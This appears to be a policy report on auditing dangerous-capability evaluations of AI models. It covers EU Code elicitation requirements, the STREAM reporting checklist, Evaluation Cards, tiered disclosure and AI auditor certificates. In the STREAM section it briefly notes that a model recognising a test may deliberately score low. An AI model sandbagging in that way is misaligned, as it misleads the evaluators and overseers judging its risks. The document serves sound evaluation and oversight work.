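Appendix 3.2 requires developers to match the elicitation abilities of the "misuse actors" (people who might use the model to cause harm) in their risk scenarios. This standard is easier to apply than "state of the art" because the auditor can compare the testers' abilities with those of a particular attacker.

For the hacking test, the auditor could ask for:

- the risk scenario and the date it was written, with the attacker's assumed staff, time, budget and tools
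- the log of every set-up the testers tried, with the hours and computing costs
- the developer's reasons for calling its methods state of the art, which Measure 10.1 requires it to record if it relies on that description
- access to the model and the tasks, so that the auditor can rerun the best set-up

Suppose the scenario describes five skilled criminals who work for three months, or about 300 person-days, and spend €200,000 on computing. The developer assigned two engineers for 15 business days, which is 30 person-days, and spent €20,000. The auditor could write:

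The testers used a tenth of the labour and a tenth of the computing budget that the attacker has in the developer's own scenario. The file contains no explanation of why this was enough to match the attacker. The test period was shorter than the 20 business days that are appropriate for most evaluations under the Code.

Two auditors should agree on each of these statements, but the developer would probably dispute what follows from them. It could argue that its engineers know the model better than any criminal and had a version without safeguards, whereas criminals would spend much of their time getting past refusals. That may well be true, but the number of hours can't show whether it is. The developer would have a stronger argument if it had recorded how the score changed as testing effort increased, or if an independent team with the attacker's full budget had failed to do much better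 on unseen tasks.

A more serious problem is that the developer writes the scenario. If the developer had described one amateur working for a weekend, 30 person-days would have been plenty. The chapter requires scenarios to be "appropriate", so the auditor would have to judge whether the scenario's attacker was realistic before comparing any numbers.

For model theft, the glossary describes a group of attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals, with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and major existing infrastructure for cyberattacks. The chapter has no equivalent description of someone who misuses a model. Adding one would make the elicitation clause much easier to audit, although the AI Office would have to revise the figures as computing became cheaper and attackers got better tools.

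### Microsoft's objection and the case for open wording

While the Code was still in draft, Microsoft argued that the field was not ready for compulsory external testing. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* says that people are still developing criteria for judging whether external tests are valid, and that few experts can assess the risks. The document is unsigned, but *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2026), in Germany's lobby register, lists it under Microsoft's German subsidiary and shows that the company sent it to the economics ministry on 8 April 2025.

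Microsoft wanted external assessment to be optional. It pointed out that the AI Act allows internal or external testing, and it worried that compulsory assessments would use up limited resources for little benefit. It also opposed fixed qualifications for evaluators, because there were no standards for judging competence and a preference for PhDs could exclude capable people from other backgrounds.

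Microsoft was right that the criteria were unfinished, and the later NIST and Network documents still leave much to judgement. But if this makes it impossible to establish that an outsider's hacking test is valid, the same is true of the developer's own test, and the developer has more to gain from a reassuring result. The shortage of qualified evaluators is a better argument for flexibility. The final chapter keeps external testing but excuses developers who cannot find an evaluator, and it calls its list of qualifications indicative.

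The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, took the opposite position. In its entry in the same register, *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (2025), it said the Code should require testing by qualified independent third parties.

There is a good case for leaving the choice of evaluation methods open. Bitkom, a German digital industry association, welcomed the Code's focus on safety results over prescribed methods because the technology changes so quickly. Paskov and colleagues, who were not writing for industry, also warned that rigid standards could hold back better evaluations and even do harm. A benchmark named in the Code in July 2025 might have leaked or become too easy by the time the Commission's enforcement powers began.

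Paskov and colleagues proposed supplementing open wording with detailed evaluation standards, which a standing taskforce of independent researchers would write and keep up to date. In their statement, the chairs similarly recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases and continuous guidance from the AI Office on how to comply. Two years is much longer than many benchmarks last, so most of the detail would have to come from the guidance.

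Someone also has to follow the field closely enough to write that guidance and enforce a duty that changes as the field advances. In July 2025 the chairs wrote that this was "nobody's job" at the AI Office, because it had too few staff and they constantly faced urgent deadlines. They called for a dedicated foresight unit and for 100 people in the office's AI safety unit. Without such expertise, the AI Office could still easily confirm that a developer had filed a Model Report with five samples per evaluation, but would struggle to show that the developer's elicitation had fallen behind the state of the art.

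## Developers' reports scored against the STREAM checklist

Under the EU Code, developers send Model Reports to the AI Office. Everyone else relies on the model reports, often called system cards, that developers publish with a new model. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for these public reports in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. The standard covers benchmarks that test whether a model knows enough chemistry or biology to help someone make a weapon.

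### How STREAM awards credit

STREAM came out in August 2025. Its eight authors include researchers from METR, the policy group GovAI, and SecureBio, which builds biological tests for AI models. The three lead authors each expanded an earlier checklist and then merged their drafts. They revised the result after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people also tried a near-final version on two model reports, and the authors clarified the wording in response.

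The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | Information the report must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test concerns, the scores that would rule it in or out, and an example question |
| Construction and grading | 9 | The number and type of questions, the origin of the answer key, and the grading process |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, the active safeguards, and the methods used to get the best performance |
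| Performance | 3 | Scores, uncertainty, and results under other test conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Human scores, or a reason for leaving them out and another comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | Conclusions, evidence that would have changed them, a forecast, the time allowed for review, and disagreements |

Some criteria are alternatives. If people grade the answers, three criteria on human graders apply; if a model grades them, three others do.

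Each criterion has minimum requirements and further requirements for full credit. A report gets half a point if it meets all the minimum requirements, and one point if it also meets all or most of the others. It gets nothing if it misses any minimum requirement, however much other detail it gives. Only information in the report itself counts, so a developer can't rely on human scores that appear in the benchmark's original paper. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every criterion.

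### Two criteria in detail

One elicitation criterion requires the report to specify "the actions taken to surface the full range of model capabilities during evaluation". To meet the minimum, the report must state how the testers prompted the model, how they sampled its answers, whether it had tools, and whether they built software around it. This list leaves scorers less room to disagree than the general wording does. Full credit also requires the limits on time or tokens, settings such as temperature, the process for designing prompts, and the data used for any further training. The testers must describe all this in "a high degree of detail", a phrase that scorers could still interpret differently.

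Another criterion requires "confidence intervals (or other uncertainty measures) for performance statistics". To meet the minimum, a report must give either an interval with its confidence level or a standard error. For full credit, it must also give the number of runs and present the figures in text, a table or a clearly labelled graph. Two scorers should almost always agree on this criterion.

Scorers could still give full credit to the wrong interval. In STREAM's own model answer, an imaginary AI system averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. The standard deviation is 8.2 points, so the standard error is 8.2/√10, or 2.6 points, and twice that is the example's margin of 5.2 points. The interval therefore seems to cover only variation between runs and to leave out uncertainty from the choice of questions. If the test had 48 questions, as in another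 of STREAM's examples, the choice of questions alone could produce a margin of up to about 14 points.

### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who had co-written STREAM, used it in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* to score the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports of the time, and the companies had published them before STREAM existed.

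For most tests, two analysts independently scored every criterion and wrote down the evidence and their reasons, but only one analyst did the initial scoring of the Gemini report. All three authors then met to settle disagreements, usually by consensus and in a few cases by majority vote. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising the scores.

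Of the 23 criteria counted, 16 were met by at least one test in the three reports, eight fully and eight partly. No single test met that many. Claude's report met at most 11 of 23 applicable criteria for any one test, even counting partial credit, and Gemini's met at most 5 of 19. OpenAI's met 11 of 20 for ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk.

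The companies omitted different things. All three had used a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in laboratory work:

| Information | o3 | Claude 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled confidence intervals for the virology test | No | No | Yes |
| Human experts' scores on the virology test | Yes | Yes | No |
| An example question from any test | No | No | No |
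| The elicitation details STREAM requires | No | No | No |
| Specific results that would have changed the conclusion | No | No | No |

Some of these gaps change how a reader would interpret the scores. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications, Gemini outscored the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. However, the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

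The o3 report shows that disclosing the question format may not be enough for readers to interpret the scores correctly. OpenAI stated that its virology questions had a single correct choice, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later recommended a harder format in which the model must find every correct choice. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report might have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1, but the easier format may not have revealed the difference.

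Anthropic used a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons. From that number, an auditor can calculate that a score of 60% would have a margin of error of about 17 points. But without an example question, the auditor can't tell whether the test requires planning or only recall of facts.

Reed and colleagues do not report how often the two analysts agreed before the meetings. They found that scoring required some subjective judgement even with STREAM's detailed rules, and they accept that reasonable people could disagree with their scores. Bean and colleagues' reviewers often disagreed about apparently simple questions, so the two analysts may not have agreed often either. The analysts had also helped write the criteria, so even if they did agree, outsiders might interpret the criteria differently.

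The scores are also old, and Reed and colleagues thought that reports were becoming more detailed, so the results are a poor guide to what developers disclosed in 2026. McCaslin and colleagues called STREAM "version 1" and expected to revise it.

### Evaluation Cards

Scoring by hand is slow. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, automated a simpler check. Their system, which they described in June 2026, combines almost 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. It computes four signals:

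| Signal | What the software checks | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the record includes basic test settings | 96.5% of records lack at least one |
| Completeness | How many of 28 descriptive fields are filled in for a benchmark | The median is 10.7% |
| Provenance | Whether the developer or someone else reported the score, and what risks the benchmark has | For 98.2% of model–benchmark pairs, only one party reported a score |
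| Comparability | Whether scores for the same model and benchmark differ by more than 5% | 52% of 181 groups with scores from several organisations do |

The records omitted the limit on the model's output length in 95.6% of cases and the temperature in 93.9%. Records of tests of AI agents always omitted the evaluation plan and its limits. Ghosh and colleagues also compared 180 cases in which a developer and an outsider had tested the same model on the same benchmark. On average, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers' contained none.

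These figures partly reflect how the database works. A setting counts as missing if it isn't in the database, even if the developer published it in a footnote. Outsiders may also look better because some of their results come from testing software that exports its settings automatically.

The median completeness score of 10.7%, or three of 28 fields, probably reflects the coverage of an automated tool more than how well authors document their benchmarks. The system gets most of its benchmark descriptions from this tool, which had covered only 211 of the 635 benchmarks in the database. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a description from the tool scored 93% for completeness, and the others scored 11%.

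Name matching can cause errors too. The system lists two scores for Llama 3.2 on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, 20.9% and 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

An auditor can repeat this kind of check more reliably than STREAM's, because the same code and data should always produce the same flags. But the auditor would have to read the original report before accusing a developer of leaving something out.

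### Full marks for a poor evaluation

A STREAM score measures how much a reader can learn about an evaluation from the developer's report. McCaslin and colleagues state that a report can meet the standard even if its evaluations are highly flawed, and that nobody should use the score directly to judge whether a model is safe.

A report could get full marks on STREAM while describing a test that no careful auditor would rely on, because admitting a weakness counts as disclosure. Suppose a developer has a language model grade the answers and never compares the model's grades with a human's. The developer can get full credit on the grading criterion by admitting this and briefly explaining why. The same applies if it never tries other test conditions. It can also say that nobody checked the answer key, that it didn't register its interpretation in advance, and that the safety team had one day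 to review the results.

These admissions are still valuable because they give the auditor something to object to. Reed and colleagues could identify the problem with o3's virology score partly because OpenAI had stated the question format. STREAM checks whether such details are present, which lets an auditor check whether they are adequate.

None of STREAM's 28 criteria requires the developer to report a search for contamination or to say whether the model seemed to recognise the test. Evaluation Cards has no separate field for contamination either, although Ghosh and colleagues plan to add one. When a developer claims that a model lacks dangerous knowledge, omitting test recognition is more serious than omitting contamination, because a model that recognises the test may deliberately score low.

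Ghosh and colleagues give no grades or pass marks because they want to discourage "safetywashing", in which developers present complete documentation as evidence of a rigorous test. STREAM does award points, but adding them up would make a missing description of how graders were recruited count as much as missing elicitation details, so an auditor should report each criterion separately.

### Secrecy and tiered reporting

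A good biological test can also get a low score for disclosure. Its best questions, and a full account of how the testers got past the model's safeguards, may contain information that would help an attacker. A trivial quiz doesn't have this problem because all of it can be published.

STREAM allows developers to black out dangerous parts of the example question. They can also withhold other sensitive details without losing credit if they give those details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body provides a statement for the report.

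The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* offers a more general solution. The Forum, an association of AI developers, sorts information by who should see it:

- The public should get the research question, the general method, the main findings, the limitations and usually the names of the models. For benchmarks, it should also get one example question, with dangerous details removed.
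- Trusted networks, such as government agencies and selected researchers, should get the full threat scenarios, the detailed methods and most elicitation details.
- Only the developer and a few others who need the information should get exploitable weaknesses, private datasets and specifics of the training data.

The results can change the tier. For example, the Forum would keep a model's name out of a public report if the test revealed a serious weakness that attackers could exploit.

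STREAM and the Forum both recommend that developers publish an example question, but none of the three reports from 2025 included one. STREAM also recommends including elicitation details in the public report unless they are sensitive, while the Forum recommends publishing only general information, such as the hours spent. The Forum acknowledges that many experts favour full publication but says there was not enough consensus. Its members also have a commercial interest in secrecy, since a good elicitation method can be valuable.

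The Forum reports that some experts think developers should disclose more when they claim that a model *lacks* a dangerous capability, because the results then give an attacker less to exploit. That is also when an auditor most needs to know how hard the testers tried. The argument would narrow this disagreement, but it doesn't justify publishing everything, because the methods might still help someone with a stronger model.

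Tiered reporting makes the public depend on whoever sees the private material. If an institute says it received the elicitation log, that shows only that the log exists. It would be much better evidence if the institute said it had rerun the best set-up, obtained a similar score and found the elicitation effort sufficient for the threat in question. STREAM's rules do not settle how much checking must support such a statement.

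### A change of test format

STREAM was written for benchmarks, but many of its requirements would apply to other kinds of test. The first two columns of this table summarise requirements it already contains. The last suggests equivalents for human uplift studies:

| Requirement | Written questions | Agent tasks | Uplift study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Number of questions | Number of subtasks | Number of participants |
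| Elicitation | Prompts, sampling and tools | Also the surrounding software and test environment | Participants' training and time with the model |
| Scoring | Answer format and grading | Definition of success | Definition of success, and whether graders knew who had used AI |
| Comparison | Human scores or another reference point | Human scores or another reference point | A group without the model |

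An uplift study would need further criteria, such as how the researchers assigned people to groups and how many people dropped out. McCaslin and colleagues say version 1 is not sufficient for such studies and refer researchers to reporting guidelines from medicine, including those for clinical trials.

In *Eval Factsheets*, Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025) tried to cover every evaluation format with one form. Its 27 questions concern who made an evaluation, what it measures, what data it uses, how it works and how reliable it is. They completed the form for tests of image recognition, programming and conversation. These broad questions should be easier to apply to new formats than STREAM's. However, the form describes an evaluation in general, so it gives an auditor less information about how hard the testers tried with a particular model.

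STREAM's main requirements are durable, but some of the details under them will become outdated. Astra, for example, kept its reasoning between steps for the higher of its two ARC-AGI-3 scores. A 2026 report could list the prompts, sampling method, tools and surrounding software but omit whether the model did this. One scorer might treat memory as part of the surrounding software and deduct credit for the omission, while another might not. The broader requirement to report how testers brought out "the full range" of capabilities clearly covers whether the model kept its reasoning.

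The reproducibility signal in Evaluation Cards depends more on current tools because software can only check for fields that someone has named. For an ordinary benchmark, a record with a temperature and an output limit would pass, even if nobody had recorded what memory the model had.

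## What AI auditor certificates examine

A detailed model report is useful only to an auditor who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one. Four organisations have written down what AI auditors, or people in related jobs, should know. Three of them run exams and publish at least an outline of what the exams cover.

### The four programmes

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, offers the Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) certificate to candidates who already hold a recognised audit or accounting qualification. ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* divides the 90 questions between AI governance and risk (33%), AI operations (46%), and AI auditing tools and techniques (21%). The topic closest to evaluation method is "testing techniques for AI solutions", one of seven under AI operations. The outline gives no weights for individual topics, but if all seven counted equally, this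 one would get about six questions. The outline also lists 23 tasks, such as evaluating a company's privacy programme, but none mentions whether a test supports the claim a developer bases on it.

The exam may go further than the outline, but outsiders can't check because ISACA forbids candidates to disclose or discuss the questions. ISACA sells a review manual and a database of more than 200 practice questions, according to its *AI auditing needs leaders. Become one*.

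The IAPP, which began as an association of privacy professionals, certifies AI Governance Professionals (AIGP). These people manage how an organisation builds and uses AI, so the certificate isn't strictly for auditors. IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) lists 13 competencies, including one on the data used to train and test a model and another on "key activities to assess the AI system". According to IAPP's *Q1 2025 Annual Updates*, the 2025 revision removed "content deemed too technical and not tied to governance", along with laws and frameworks that nobody had yet approved or adopted. Under that rule, NIST's draft guidance on evaluations would not qualify until NIST finalises it.

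BABL AI, a company that audits algorithms, also trains auditors. Its *AI & Algorithm Auditor Certificate Program Handbook* (2024) describes five courses, including one on the statistics of AI testing. That course covers sampling, standard errors, hypothesis tests, and internal and external validity. Students also learn to compare the inputs a test covers with those the system will receive in use. Full certification requires a capstone project and an exam of about 40 questions.

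The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors (IAAA) dates from late 2023. BABL AI's founder is one of its central members, so the IAAA's programme is not independent of BABL AI's. Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023) reported that the IAAA planned a code of conduct, training and eventually a certificate. The IAAA's Certification Working Group, led by an executive at the compliance firm A-LIGN, has since created an Audit Body of Knowledge, according to the introduction to A-LIGN's *The Seville Declaration on the Professionalisation of AI Auditing* (2025). The introduction does not describe what the Body of Knowledge contains or how the IAAA would examine people on it.

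The table shows what the outlines and the BABL AI handbook name:

| | ISACA | IAPP | BABL AI | IAAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | Not named | Not named | Not by name, but includes related kinds of validity | Not stated |
| Elicitation | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not stated |
| Contamination | Not named | Not named | Not by name, but the glossary keeps test data out of development | Not stated |
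| Uncertainty | Not named | Not named | Named, with standard errors and hypothesis tests | Not stated |
| Published weights | By domain only | A minimum and maximum number of questions per area | None | Not stated |
| Type of answer | Multiple choice, one best answer | Multiple choice, sometimes with several correct options | Multiple choice and short written answers | Not stated |

All three sample questions in the IAPP guide test recall. One asks for the primary purpose of an AI impact assessment. ISACA's questions can require some judgement, because candidates may have to choose the "best" of four plausible answers. ISACA bans calculators and paper, so its exam involves little calculation.

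BABL AI's ten published sample questions are more varied. Most concern an algorithm that ranks job applicants by how closely their CVs match the job description. In one question, examinees calculate the ratio of women's selection rate to men's when the company selects 30% of women and 40% of men (30/40, or 0.75). In another, they identify the assumption behind ranking applicants by similarity, which is that the most similar CV belongs to the best candidate. That question is about construct validity, although the handbook doesn't use the term.

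The same case contains a flaw that none of the ten questions covers. Experts tried several versions of the algorithm and chose one that ranked applicants as they would have. The case doesn't describe checking that version on new jobs, so the good match may be partly luck. A short question about this would test whether candidates understand held-out data.

### Four sample questions

None of the following questions comes from a real exam. The question on uncertainty supplies the formula, as BABL AI's examiners do:

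> A model solves 80 of 400 tasks, which are independent random draws from a larger pool. The policy limit is 25%, and the developer's decision rule requires the whole 95% interval to lie below it. Does the model pass? Would it pass if the tasks came in 100 independent groups of four, and the model solved all or none of the tasks in each group? Use SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) and a margin of two standard errors.

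In the model answer, the score is 20% and the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 400), or 2 points. The interval runs from 16% to 24%, so the model passes. With groups, there are only 100 independent pieces of evidence, so the standard error is 4 points. The interval then runs from 12% to 28%, and the model does not pass.

This question has a single defensible answer, and the numbers are simple enough for an exam without calculators. So does the next one, on contamination:

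> A model scores 85% on 1,000 public questions and 84% on 1,000 new questions about the same subject. An older model, trained before anyone wrote either set, scores 50% on the public questions and 62% on the new ones. Which conclusion does the evidence best support?
>
> A. The newer model did not train on the public questions.
>
> B. The newer model certainly trained on the public questions.
>
> C. The new questions are probably easier, so the newer model's similar scores do not rule out contamination.
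>
> D. The older model trained on the new questions.

The correct answer is C. The older model can't have seen either set, so its 12-point gap suggests a difference in difficulty. A candidate who looks only at the newer model's scores will choose A. B is an overstatement, because a strong model may get most of the questions right in either set and gain little from easier ones.

The question on elicitation has one part of each kind:

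> A developer gives its model one attempt at each of 120 hacking tasks, with no tools and a limit of 20,000 tokens per attempt. The model solves 36 tasks (30%). Of the 84 failures, 48 occurred because the model ran out of tokens. The developer concludes that no attacker could get the model to solve more than 30% of such tasks. (a) What would the score have been if the model had solved those 48 tasks as well? (b) Does the evidence support the developer's conclusion, and what should the auditor request?

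The model answer to (a) is 84 of 120, or 70%. The answer to (b) is no, because the model ran out of tokens on 40% of the tasks, so the score partly reflects the developer's own limit. The 70% is also not an upper limit, because tools might help with the other 36 failures. The auditor should ask why the developer set the token limit and request a rerun with the tools and budget of a realistic attacker.

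Examiners should agree on part (a) and on the "no" in part (b). But candidates could defend very different budgets for a realistic attacker, so examiners would have to mark the reasons they give. The question on construct validity consists entirely of such an argument:

> A model correctly answers 45% of 300 multiple-choice questions about laboratory safety regulations. The developer concludes that the model could not help a novice with laboratory work. Identify the weakest inference in this argument, explain what is wrong with it, and propose evidence that would fill the gap. (6 marks)

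Model answer: The weakest inference is from the model's knowledge of regulations to its ability to help someone carry out a procedure. A model could remember regulations badly but still explain techniques well or work out why an experiment failed. The developer could have novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model and compare their success. It could also limit its claim to the model's knowledge of regulations.

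Examiners could give two marks for each part. Candidates should get full marks for the evidence if they propose either a study with novices or expert-written questions on failed experiments. They should get none for it if they only ask for more questions about regulations, because those would measure the same narrow knowledge more precisely.

Written arguments are harder to mark consistently. One of BABL AI's short-answer questions reduces this problem by requiring candidates to describe a risk of discrimination by naming the group at risk, the feature that causes the risk and the exact mechanism. An examining body could also have two people mark a sample of scripts independently and publish how often they agree. Bean and colleagues' expert reviewers often disagreed, so the body shouldn't assume that agreement will be high.

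Turning the arguments into multiple-choice questions would make marking easier, but many candidates would recognise an answer such as "rerun the test with a larger token limit" among four options without being able to think of it themselves. Auditors have to come up with the objection on their own, because the files they review don't list options.

### Would a 2023 question still be fair?

An exam's questions can outlast the benchmarks they mention. IAPP typically replaces about 10–15% of each version of its exam every year. At that rate, at least 55% of the questions in a given version would still be there after three years. The table shows how four imaginary questions from 2023 would have aged by late 2026:

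| Question from 2023 | Expected answer in 2023 | Fair in late 2026? | Necessary changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a high score on GSM8K show that a model reasons mathematically? | No, only that it solves grade-school word problems | Yes | Describe the benchmark, since newer auditors may never have used it |
| Which settings should testers record? | The wording of the prompt and the number of worked examples | No | Accept memory, tools, reasoning effort and token budget |
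| How can testers keep the answers away from a model? | Keep the test out of the training data | Only in part | Add answers that the model finds during the test |
| What is the 95% interval for 120 successes in 200 independent tasks? | About 53% to 67% | Yes | None |

The elicitation question is the most outdated. Under the old marking scheme, a well-informed candidate in 2026 might answer "memory and token budget" and get no marks, while someone who had memorised an old textbook would get full marks. The examiners could keep the question but would need a new marking scheme, which would last longer if it awarded marks for explaining why a setting affects the score.

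BABL AI's October 2024 handbook has aged similarly. Its sample case uses a particular OpenAI model to convert text into numbers, and its glossary gives GPT-3 and GPT-4 as prominent examples of language models. Those names are dated, but the ratio of 0.75 and the assumption about similar CVs are unaffected. The 2025 revision of the AIGP outline, by contrast, added an item that required candidates to understand ARIA, a NIST programme on AI safety measurement. If NIST changed or ended the programme, the IAPP would have to rewrite the item.

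Regular reviews help only if the reviewers look at the marking schemes as well as the topics. When the IAPP released its first AIGP body of knowledge in 2023, it planned to review it every six months. Some benchmarks don't last that long, so examiners would do better to include the facts about a benchmark in the question than to expect candidates to remember them.

### Governance auditors or missing knowledge

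The gaps in these outlines may be deliberate, because the programmes may be training governance auditors, who examine a company's policies, controls and records and leave the evaluations to technical specialists. ISACA's *Why IT Auditors Need AAIA* says the certificate suits auditors who already understand the audit process and want to learn how AI is changing it. BABL AI says more explicitly that its statistics course is meant to let non-technical auditors communicate with specialists and point out what the specialists need to focus on. Its graduates are supposed to work under a more experienced auditor.

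This division of labour is normal in auditing. For example, an accountant who audits a mining company doesn't have to be a geologist. On this view, it would be wrong to criticise ISACA for leaving out elicitation.

The other explanation is that the profession has not yet agreed on its core knowledge, so there is little to examine. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* found no consensus in 2024 on how auditors should perform audits. The Seville Declaration supports this explanation more directly, because AI auditors wrote it about their own field. It came out of a meeting that Stanford University organised on 26–27 June 2025, with support from the IAAA and the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, and the participants signed it in July. They identified gaps including missing professional standards, limited agreement on qualifications, and "an absence of consensus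 methods, metrics, benchmarks, and auditing procedures".

The signatories promised to define core competencies and, as a first step, to develop and test "minimum viable audit" frameworks for different uses of AI. They named four standards as examples, ISO/IEC 42001, 42006, 27001 and 27006, all of which concern management systems or the bodies that certify them. They didn't name the laboratory standard, ISO/IEC 17025, but their list was not meant to be complete.

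Both explanations are probably right. The first fits what ISACA, the IAPP and BABL AI say they are trying to do. But auditors can rely on specialists only if the specialists are competent, and none of the three outlines sets out a qualification for people who judge frontier-model evaluations. The person checking a hacking test may have no recognised qualification in evaluation method, unlike the geologist in a mining audit, who usually belongs to an established profession.

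The lead auditor also needs to know enough to question the specialist, because the IAASB's standard makes the lead auditor responsible for the conclusion. An auditor who couldn't answer the sample question about token limits might accept a specialist's assurance that 30% was the model's best. It would be reasonable to require every lead auditor to pass questions like the four above and to set a harder test for specialists.

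According to Stanford University's *Stanford AI Auditing Conference* (2025), participants planned to discuss several ways to assess auditors, including exams, portfolios and continuing education, and possible roles for ISACA and the IAPP. A portfolio would suit specialists better than a multiple-choice exam. Candidates could submit audits of real evaluations, with confidential details removed, and defend their findings to examiners who had read the same files. The examiners could also give every candidate the same file with known faults, such as a leaked answer key and a token limit that was too low, and count how many faults each candidate found.
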